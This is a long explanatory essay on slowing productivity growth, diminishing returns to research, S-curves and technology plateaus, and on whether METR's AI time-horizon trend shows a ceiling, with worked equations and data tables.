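The table shows official figures for American business. Those up to 2018 come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics study. The last row combines the bureau's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) with a newer figure for output per hour from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

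| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Growth in productivity, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 1960–73 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 1973–81 | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 1981–97 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 2005–18 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Since 2019 | 2.2% | 1.0% |

*In the last row, output per hour runs to the third quarter of 2026 and productivity to 2025.*

Only 1973–81 looks like a plateau in the strict sense. The rest of the period since about 1970 shows slower growth. Gordon does not claim otherwise. In 2016 he forecast that output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year until 2040, which has so far been too pessimistic. Growth since 2019 is close to the average for 1948–2018, though well below the pace before 1973.

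### Digital goods, services and slow adoption

Some of the apparent slowdown may reflect digital goods that the statistics miss, because GDP mostly counts what people pay for and many online services are free. If output per hour had kept growing at 2.82% after 1970, it would have been about 68% higher by 2014. To explain that whole gap, uncounted digital goods would need to have been worth about two-thirds of GDP that year. The statistics also missed a great deal before 1970, including much of the benefit of clean running water and lower infant mortality. Gordon cites Nick Crafts's calculation that counting the value of longer lives triples the growth of income per person between 1900 and 1950.

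Another reply is that productivity growth slowed because the economy shifted from manufacturing to services. If productivity grows by 3% a year in goods and 1% in services, and each makes up half the economy, the average is 2%. If services grow to four-fifths of the economy, the average falls to 1.4%, even though neither sector has slowed. Services account for about 80% of American output, and Gregory Clark, whom Gordon cites, notes that many service jobs, such as cooking and cleaning, have barely changed since the Middle Ages. The shift explains part of the slowdown, but it was too gradual to explain the sudden changes around 1973, 1997 and 2005.

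The third reply is that inventions take decades to raise productivity. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) retells the economic historian Paul David's account of electric motors. Factory owners had arranged their machines around one large engine, which drove them through belts. Electricity allowed a better layout, but only if owners redesigned the factory. Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth surged ten years later, but only for about eight years. Such delays are a good reason not to dismiss a new technology early, but the inventions of the 1970s and 1980s have had plenty of time to raise productivity.

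Slower productivity growth may also have causes other than slower invention. The Bureau of Labor Statistics discusses several possibilities, including weaker competition, the 2008 financial crisis and a tendency for the most productive firms to expand less than they used to. The crisis can't have started the slowdown, because growth in output per hour fell every year from 2002 to 2006.

### Why growth may need ever more researchers

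The economist Charles Jones has developed a model in which progress slows unless the research workforce keeps growing:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology, and *dA/dt* is the speed at which it rises.
- *L* is the number of researchers.
- *δ* is a constant that sets how much a given research effort achieves.
- *λ* is usually between 0 and 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers achieve twice as much. If it is 0.5, they achieve only 41% more.
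- *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If it is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a steady percentage rate. If it is positive, research has diminishing returns.

The steady growth rate follows in four steps:

1. Divide both sides by *A*. The growth rate of technology, *g*, is then *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).
2. For *g* to stay constant, *L*^*λ* must grow exactly as fast as *A*^*β*.
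3. If the number of researchers grows at a rate of *n*, *L*^*λ* grows at *λn*. Likewise, *A*^*β* grows at *βg*.
4. Setting *λn* equal to *βg* gives *g* = *λn*/*β*.

Growth tends towards this rate. If technology advances faster, ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce expands, so progress slows.

Suppose that *λ* is 1, *β* is 3, and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year. Technology then grows by 1% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, *n* is zero and so is the steady growth rate, but it takes a long time to get there:

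| Years after the workforce stops growing | Growth in technology per year | Level of technology | Level if 1% growth had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 33 | 0.5% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 20 |

Technology never reaches a ceiling in this example because the same researchers keep finding new ideas. But someone alive in year 300 would see technology improve by only about 6% over a 60-year lifetime.

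### How much harder have ideas become to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity, which they define as the percentage growth in a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. If growth stays the same while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity halves.

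Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. For crop yields it fell by about 5% a year on average, though the figure varies a lot by crop and by which research is included. In medicine, the number of new drugs per researcher fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2015. The years of life saved per published cancer trial also fell sharply after 1985, having risen in the decade before.

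Across the US economy, the number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has roughly halved. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

Critics object that the result depends on measuring progress in percentages. A researcher who adds the same number of kilograms to the wheat yield every year appears to become less productive, because the same gain is a smaller percentage of a larger yield. If chip progress is measured in transistors added per chip instead, the average researcher became more than 100,000 times as productive. Percentages are still the better scale for explaining economic growth, which economists also measure in percentages. The decline in medicine doesn't depend on percentages, since it also appears in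 counts of drugs and years of life.

The definition also treats duplicated work as a sign that ideas are harder to find. If *λ* is 0.5, an 18-fold increase in researchers is only about a fourfold increase in useful effort, so chip research became about four times harder instead of 18.

A more serious problem is that research is hard to match to its results. Much agricultural research aims at something other than higher yields, and productivity in the whole economy depends on competition, regulation and recessions as well as on ideas. The factor of 41 is therefore the least reliable of these numbers as a measure of how hard ideas are to find. A single product such as the computer chip could also reach its own limits while researchers find easier opportunities elsewhere. But the decline in research productivity appears in very different fields, and the blog Nintil points to a follow-up by Böing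 and Hünermund, who found it in China and Germany too. The evidence for diminishing returns to research seems strong, though the exact rates are uncertain. Progress can still continue at the same pace if research effort grows enough, as it did with chips, whose density kept doubling for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers.

### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

In a 2023 *Nature* study of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a change in the kind of work researchers produce. They scored each paper using all the works from the next five years that cited the paper or anything in its reference list. A later work counts as +1 if it cites the paper but none of the paper's references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The paper's score is the average of these values. A high score suggests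 that the paper made earlier work obsolete.

Average disruption scores fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field of science, and by around 80% to 90% for patents between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant. That would fit Bloom and colleagues' results, with far more researchers producing about as many breakthroughs as before.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) argues that the measured decline in disruptiveness comes mostly from faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later work can be counted as citing them, so the paper gets the maximum disruptiveness score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Most works with that score have no recorded references, and they make up a shrinking share of the data. Removing the works that score exactly 1 greatly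 reduces the decline.

Park and colleagues defended their finding in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They found that papers without references score 0.69 points higher, on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores still fall after allowing for this, but by 1969 the average paper scored only 0.013 points lower than in the mid-1940s. A change that small can still matter, because most papers score close to zero. However, reference lists have also grown longer, which lowers scores because later authors are more likely to cite something on a long list. The decline probably isn't entirely an artefact, but it is much weaker evidence of a slowdown than the productivity figures.

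### What if the population shrinks?

Jones argued in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) that the expected fall in world population could bring stagnation. In the example above, a constant number of researchers makes ever slower progress but never stops. If the number instead shrinks by 1% a year, all future research adds up to 100 years of work by today's number of researchers. Technology then never rises more than 59% above its present level because there are too few people to do the research, even if further advances are possible.

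The number of researchers can keep growing for some time after population peaks, because only a small share of people do research. Talented people in poorer countries, for example, are less likely to become scientists. But that share can't rise forever, so birth rates would eventually have to recover for the number of researchers to keep growing. If AI could do research, *n* would depend on how fast people build and improve computers instead of on births. With the numbers above, a research workforce growing by 30% a year would raise technology by 10% a year.

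### Has AI ended the slowdown?

AI has had little visible effect on productivity so far. In the first official estimate, US productivity grew by 0.8% in 2025, down from about 1.5% in 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) conclude that AI's effects are small and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

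Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, reached a similar view in November 2026. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, he sees signs of higher productivity from AI but calls them "debatable and not large" (Furman, 2026). He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These gains come from extra spending, so they are not evidence that AI has made workers more productive.

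Researchers disagree about how to interpret the faster growth in output per hour. According to Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson believes that the productivity gains have begun. He argues that companies first spend years retraining staff and reorganising, which holds measured productivity down, and benefit later. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* counters that the boom disappears after adjusting for changes in hours worked or in how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. The pandemic also makes the figures harder to interpret. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, attributes most of the swing in productivity in those years to such effects and to changes in who was working.

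Brynjolfsson and Gordon have a bet on productivity growth, described in geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 through 2029. Growth has averaged about 2.2% a year so far, so roughly 1% a year from here would be enough. Brynjolfsson could therefore win even if AI contributes very little, because much of the growth came before most firms started using it.

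## Why do single technologies level off?

A country's productivity can keep rising while individual technologies stop improving. The usual explanation for such plateaus is the S-curve. Its standard form, the logistic curve, dates from 1838, when the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst used it to describe a population that gradually runs out of food and space.

### The logistic equation

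dy/dt = ky(1 − y/K)

- *y* is the level of whatever is growing, and *dy/dt* is the speed at which it rises.
- *K* is the ceiling.
- *ky* on its own would be exponential growth at a rate of *k*. Far below the ceiling, the rest of the equation hardly matters.
- 1 − *y*/*K* is the share of the ceiling still left. It starts close to 1 and shrinks to zero, which brings growth to a halt.

To solve the equation, compare *y* with the distance left to the ceiling. The ratio of *y* to *K* − *y* grows exponentially at a rate of *k*, however near the ceiling is. Working back from that ratio to *y* gives

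y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where *t₀* is the date of the inflection point. If *k* is 1 per year, the curve runs as follows:

| Years from the inflection point | Level, as a share of the ceiling | Speed, in percentage points per year | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 1.8 | 98% |
| −2 | 12% | 10.5 | 88% |
| 0 | 50% | 25 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 10.5 | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.8 | 1.8% |

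The percentage growth rate falls from the start, but the yearly gains keep getting larger until the inflection point, halfway up the curve. Someone who tracks only the yearly gains will see acceleration until then.

### Adoption and performance

An S-curve can describe how many people use a technology or how well the technology works. Adoption has to level off because the number of potential users is limited. The logistic equation describes adoption well because people often adopt a technology after seeing others use it, so adoption is fastest when there are many users to learn from and many non-users left to persuade.

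American farmers began planting hybrid corn on a large scale in the 1930s. The classic study of its spread, *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each state and district. A shorter account, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), argued that profit explained much of the variation in where each curve started, how steep it was and where it leveled off.

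- Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and they began with the largest markets. Hybrids reached 10% of the corn land in parts of Iowa in 1936, but not until after 1948 in parts of Alabama and Georgia.
- Hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere. That meant at least 7.5 extra bushels on an acre that produced 50, but only 3 or 4 on an acre that produced 20, so farmers on good land switched faster. A *k* of 1 took an area from 12% to 88% in four years, as in the table above, while a *k* of 0.5 took eight.
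- By 1959 nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt was under hybrids. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, the share had stopped at 30% to 60%, because hybrids did not pay on the poorer land.

Even these ceilings were not fixed, since better hybrids or a better market for corn could raise them. The logistic curve also doesn't explain why adoption spreads. Griliches later noted that it treats time as essentially exogenous, so adoption rises just because years pass.

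Performance has no built-in ceiling of this kind, so if it levels off, something else must be the cause. Most of the Corn Belt had finished switching to hybrids by 1959, but average American corn yields have more than tripled since then, from about 55 bushels an acre to around 180. Breeders kept improving the seed, and farmers used more fertiliser.

### What stops performance from improving?

Some designs run into a physical limit. An incandescent bulb gives more light per watt as its filament gets hotter, but the filament is made of tungsten, which melts at about 3,400 °C. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) estimate in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* that the best incandescent bulbs on sale improved by about 2% a year, with nearly 20 years between one improvement and the next. Light-emitting diodes don't need a hot filament, so this limit doesn't apply to them. They improved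 by about 14% a year and now give several times as much light per watt.

Airliners could fly faster than they do, but the cost grows faster than the benefit. A flight of 5,600 kilometres, roughly the distance from London to New York, takes 6.2 hours at 900 km/h. Doubling the speed saves 3.1 hours, and doubling it again saves only 1.6 more. Air resistance also rises steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde cruised at about 2,150 km/h and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. Only British Airways and Air France bought it, and they retired their fleets in 2003. The United States had banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise, which ruled out many routes that might have been profitable.

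Nuclear power is a stronger candidate for a plateau caused by regulation. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares American nuclear electricity with solar modules, which came into use at about the same time. Nuclear costs roughly doubled or tripled, while the price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Farmer and Lafond point out that making power stations safer costs money. Construction delays and frequent design changes also raised costs, and researchers still dispute how much of the increase came from safety rules. Nuclear power may also have improved by becoming safer, which cost figures don't measure.

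Some technologies level off because customers already have all the performance they can use. The compact disc, introduced in 1982, stores 44,100 measurements of a sound wave per second. That is enough to reproduce frequencies up to 22,050 hertz, and hardly anyone can hear above 20,000. Super Audio CD and DVD-Audio offered higher resolution from about 2000, but few people bought them, and most recorded music still uses a rate close to the CD's.

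Progress can also stop because people put their effort elsewhere. In 1970 the Apollo 13 astronauts travelled 400,171 kilometres from Earth. NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4% in the mid-1960s to about 1% in 1975, and nobody went farther for 56 years. Live Science's *The Artemis II astronauts have just flown farther from Earth* reports that a new crew broke the record in April 2026, on a flight that NASA expected to reach 406,777 kilometres. That is less than 2% farther, so the old limit had little to do with what engineers could build.

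### Why processor clock speeds stalled

A technology can stall because one of its parts stops improving. A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 66 megahertz in 1993 and at 3.8 gigahertz, nearly 60 times as fast, at the end of 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest reached about 6 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

The obstacle was that voltage could not keep falling. The heat from a transistor is roughly proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), times the square of the voltage, times how often it switches per second. For decades, engineers lowered the voltage each time they made transistors smaller. By about 2005 it had fallen to a little over one volt, and going much lower made transistors leak too much current when off. The table shows what happens when engineers shrink every length to 0.7 of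 its old value and raise the clock speed to match.

| | If voltage falls too | If voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Switches per second | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Heat per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | × 2 | × 2 |
| Heat per square millimetre | × 1 | × 2 |

Once voltage stopped falling, each new generation of chips, run at full speed, would have produced twice as much heat in the same area as the last. Chipmakers held clock speed down and used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. The number of transistors therefore kept rising, as Moore's law predicted, while clock speed levelled off. Many programs gained less than before, because extra processors help only with work that can be split up. If a tenth of a program has to run one step at a time, no number of processors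 can make it more than ten times as fast.

### How often does progress resume?

AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) collects 11 long records of performance and counts 18 plateaus in them. The plateaus lasted 21 years on average, and the periods of progress lasted 20.

| Measure | Progress stopped in | Length of plateau | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
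| Land speed record | 1909, 1939 and 1970 | 12, 24 and 27 years | Rose again each time |
| Longest bridge span | 1937 | 45 years | Rose again |
| Tallest structure | 1963 | 46 years | Rose again |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1988 | 27 years | Rose again |
| Greatest distance of people from Earth | 1970 | 56 years | Rose slightly in 2026 |
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1940 | At least 30 years | Data end in 1970 |
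| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1960 | At least 10 years | Data end in 1970 |

The count of 18 plateaus includes two periods when particle accelerators only slowed down. Of the other 16, 13 have ended in new progress. The remaining three, in tractors, steam plants and locomotives, lasted until about the end of the data. A plateau of several decades is therefore normal for a single technology, and weak evidence that it has reached its final limit.

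These figures are only a rough guide. AI Impacts looked for plateaus by eye, without a statistical test. Several of the plateaus began around the Second World War, which disrupted research everywhere at once. People also keep lists of records mainly in fields where someone still wants to break them, so abandoned technologies are probably missing.

### Does performance really follow S-curves?

Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, popularised the S-curve of performance in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. Research on a new technology achieves little at first, because engineers are still learning. Then progress speeds up, until the technology nears its limit and each further dollar of research improves it less. Foster advised companies to move to a rival technology before the old one levelled off.

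This advice is risky if a flat stretch can end, as it did for the land speed record after 24 years. In a 2005 study, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that most technologies do not follow an S-curve.

Sood, James and colleagues then tested several curves on 25 technologies in six markets, from lighting to car batteries. For each technology they recorded the best product on sale each year, set aside the last five years, and predicted them from the earlier data.

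| Forecasting method | Median error (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 |
| Logistic | 0.27 |
| No change at all | 0.24 |
| Flat periods broken by sudden jumps | 0.20 |

*Versions that use only the record of past performance.*

A forecast of no change worked better than either smooth curve, because the best available product often stays the same for years and then improves suddenly. But five years is a short test. If a technology jumps ahead once a decade, a forecast of no change will usually be right over five years and badly wrong over fifty. The result is good evidence against smooth curves, but it doesn't show that most technologies have stopped improving.

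It also doesn't directly test Foster's idea, because Foster plotted performance against research effort rather than time. The two curves can look very different when effort keeps growing, as it did for computer chips.

### Why costs look smoother

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) examined the cost of 62 technologies over periods of 10 to 39 years. Costs fell roughly exponentially, in products as different as transistors and beer. Nagy and colleagues call this a generalised Moore's law, while Sood and colleagues conclude that Moore's law does not generalise. The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because Sood and colleagues mainly reject one pace, a doubling every 18 months, whereas Nagy and colleagues let every technology have its own rate. Cost can also keep falling after performance has levelled off. For example,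 a light bulb can get cheaper for decades without giving more light per watt.

Nagy and colleagues compared Moore's law, under which cost falls exponentially over time, with Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law predicted costs slightly better, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a small advantage. The two laws are hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, and cumulative production doubles every three years, then cost falls by 20% every three years, which also fits Moore's law.

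Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, so it would fall more slowly once the market was full. Suppose an industry has made 100 million units and settles at 10 million a year. The next doubling takes 10 years, the one after that 20, and the next 40. If each doubling cuts cost by 20%, a ceiling on adoption would bring cost close to a plateau as well. Nagy and colleagues had little chance to observe this, because cumulative production was still growing roughly exponentially in nearly all of their data.

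Farmer and Lafond reached a similar result with 53 technologies. Costs fell by about 2% a year for milk and aluminium, 10% for solar modules and nearly 40% for transistors. But they had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant improvement, including petrol, gas pipelines and nuclear power. Many of their records are also too short to show a plateau. The chemical prices, for example, come from a book published in 1972, so they can't show any later levelling off.

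Their predictions from past trends were not clearly too high or too low up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted, which is a slight hint of leveling off, though few of the records were long enough to test it.

### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

A field can keep growing exponentially even if every technology in it levels off, as long as a better one replaces it each time. Devendra Sahal, whose work AI Impacts cites, described progress as a series of basic designs. Engineers improve one design until it is nearly as good as it can be, and progress resumes when someone introduces another.

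Computing is the standard example. Each of these machines used a different kind of switch:

| Machine | Switches | Additions per second | Main obstacle to going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Mark I (1944) | Relays and other moving parts | 3 | Metal parts take time to move |
| ENIAC (1945) | Vacuum tubes | 5,000 | Tubes ran hot and burned out |
| IBM 7090 (1959) | Separate transistors | 230,000 | Workers had to connect thousands of parts |
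| Cray-1 (1976) | Chips | 80 million | Heat |

Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that computing has improved faster than exponentially over the long run and suggest that Moore's law may hold only over spans of about 50 years or less.

A simple calculation shows how much the timing of new technologies affects progress. Suppose a field goes through four technologies with ceilings of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Each follows a logistic curve with a *k* of 0.3 and reaches its inflection point 20 years after the one before. Everyone uses whichever is best at the time. The last column shows what happens if the third and fourth technologies each arrive 20 years late.

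| Year | Best performance, all on time | Best performance, third technology late |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 60 | 95 | 10 |
| 70 | 500 | 50 |
| 80 | 950 | 95 |

When every technology arrives on time, performance rises tenfold every 20 years, though somewhat unevenly. The delay causes a 20-year plateau, and afterwards performance stays at a tenth of what it would have been. Each technology's performance ceiling matters as much as its arrival date. If each new ceiling were only slightly higher than the last, performance across the whole series would level off.

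The next technology also needs support while it is still worse than the old one. Early transistors sold well in hearing aids and portable radios, where small size and low power mattered more than speed. A new technology can overtake the old one more than once. Liquid-crystal screens passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind for a few years, and took the lead permanently in 2001.

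A technology that levels off does not always get a successor. Computing is a popular example partly because a successor has always appeared so far. In passenger aviation, jets replaced propellers on long routes around 1960, but supersonic aircraft never replaced ordinary jets. Lasers raised the record for the intensity of artificial light ten-billion-fold in 16 years, but the record then did not rise for 19 years.

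## Can a levelling-off be predicted before it happens?

If forecasters know a technology's ceiling, they can use a logistic curve to estimate when progress will slow. Usually they have to infer the ceiling from the early, fast part of the curve, which is harder.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Far below its ceiling *K*, a logistic curve *y* is almost the same as the exponential *K* × e^(*k*(*t* − *t₀*)). The ratio of the curve to that exponential is 1/(1 + e^(*k*(*t* − *t₀*))), which equals 1 − *y*/*K*. The percentage by which the curve falls below the exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. The table shows this for a ceiling of 100 and an early doubling time of seven months.

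| Month | Logistic curve | Exponential | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 10% |
| 11 | 25 | 33 | 25% |
| 22 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 44 | 90 | 900 | 90% |

Getting from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes about 22 months, because the ratio of the distance covered to the distance left has to rise ninefold, from 1/9 to 1. That is 3.2 doublings of seven months each.

To give 22 months' warning, a forecaster would have to detect a gap of 10% in month 0, and ordinary noise easily hides a gap that small. METR (2026), for example, estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Looking at the growth rate instead doesn't help, because in month 0 it is also only 10% below its starting value.

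Trying to calculate the ceiling makes the problem worse. Three evenly spaced measurements, *y₀*, *y₁* and *y₂*, are enough to fix a logistic curve, and its ceiling is

K = (y₁²(y₀ + y₂) − 2y₀y₁y₂) / (y₁² − y₀y₂)

On a pure exponential, *y₁*² equals *y₀y₂*, so the bottom of the fraction is zero and there is no ceiling. Early on an S-curve, the bottom is a small difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a slight error in either changes the answer enormously. On the curve in the table, the true values 28 months before month 0, 14 months before it and in month 0 itself are 0.69, 2.70 and 10. Suppose that only the middle measurement is wrong:

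| Middle measurement | Calculated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 5% too low | None: growth appears faster than exponential |
| 2% too low | 324 |
| Correct | 100 |
| 2% too high | 61 |
| 5% too high | 41 |

More measurements would reduce the random error, but they can't show whether the later path will be logistic at all.

### Two famous forecasts

In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University drew a logistic curve through the US censuses of 1790, 1850 and 1910. It gave a ceiling of 197 million people and an inflection point in 1914.

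| Year | Pearl and Reed's curve (millions) | Actual population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122 | 123 |
| 1940 | 136 | 132 |
| 1950 | 149 | 151 |
| 1960 | 159 | 179 |
| 1970 | 168 | 203 |
| 2020 | 190 | 331 |

Pearl and Reed's forecast was within 2% after thirty years, but the baby boom and later immigration then carried the population far past their predicted limit of 197 million. They had acknowledged that some new factor might speed up growth, but thought it improbable. Their limit was also sensitive to small errors in the data. A 5% error in the 1850 census would have moved it to 170 or 247 million, depending on the direction of the error, even though the population in 1910 was already nearly half of 197 million.

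In 1956, M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted when United States oil output would peak. He worked from estimates of how much oil the country could ever produce, rather than from the trend in past output, and assumed that output would rise and fall in a bell shape as the oil ran out. A total of 150 billion barrels implied a peak around 1965, and 200 billion implied one around 1970. Output did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale, and output passed the old record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day by 2024.

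Hubbert's US forecast was right for almost four decades because he had a reasonable estimate of the oil that existing methods could reach. His world forecast was much worse. He expected production to peak around 2000, but that year it was about twice what he had predicted and still rising.

### How METR estimates time horizons

The same problem arises with the best-known trend in AI. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it as follows:

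1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate.
2. The model attempts each task six times. Most tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the result.
3. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*β*, where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls off with length. If *β* is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes a third of two-hour tasks and two-thirds of half-hour tasks.
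4. To find the trend, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the best models' horizons, plotted against their release dates.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which models usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon has an even chance of success on average across such tasks, but its chance varies from task to task. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might need much less time.

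| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

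*All but the last row come from METR's January 2026 update; Lee gives METR's figure for Opus 4.6.*

### Is the trend speeding up?

The original estimate was a doubling about every seven months since 2019. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt calculated that the doubling time had been about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt noted that the release of o3 might have caused a single jump, with progress afterwards closer to the old pace, and expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. Greenblatt still took the figures as evidence that progress had not reached the top of an S-curve soon after GPT-4.

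In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth looks faster when measured from a later starting date, whereas an approaching ceiling would make it look slower. But the estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. The enlarged task set lowered them for versions of GPT-4 and raised them for newer models, and METR suspects that the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

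A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always require the same improvement in a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 and the end of 2024, so some of the growth in those years required relatively little improvement. Horizons then kept doubling at least as fast on harder tasks, which makes the recent growth more impressive.

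METR does not fit a logistic curve to its data, partly because small differences in early results would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. It also argues that a logistic curve fits poorly because growth has not slowed. That argument is weaker, since a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would fit just as well as an exponential.

### A forecast of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a plateau just as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a single logistic curve to METR's original estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. The models released on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes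 in that version of the data. If the inflection point was halfway to the ceiling, the ceiling was between three and four hours.

Their second model splits ability into two parts:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

- *h* is the time horizon.
- *b* is the ability of the base model, before it learns to reason step by step.
- *r* is the quality of its reasoning, which counts as zero for models without such training.
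- *γ₁* and *γ₂* are constants that set how much each part contributes.

Ge and colleagues modelled *b* and *r* as logistic curves over time. They estimated that the inflection point for base ability was 21 November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Their estimate for reasoning was 6 June 2026. By these estimates, base models began to level off in late 2024, and reasoning kept overall ability growing.

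They compared this version with several alternatives:

| Curve | Typical error, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 5 |
| Two parts, each logistic | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 18 |
| Two parts, each a flexible curve | 23 |
| Two parts, each exponential | 54 |

*Square roots of the published mean squared errors.*

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They chose the single logistic curve to minimise this kind of error, whereas METR fitted its exponential to logarithms. They also judged every curve on the data they had used to fit it, which favours curves with more adjustable numbers.

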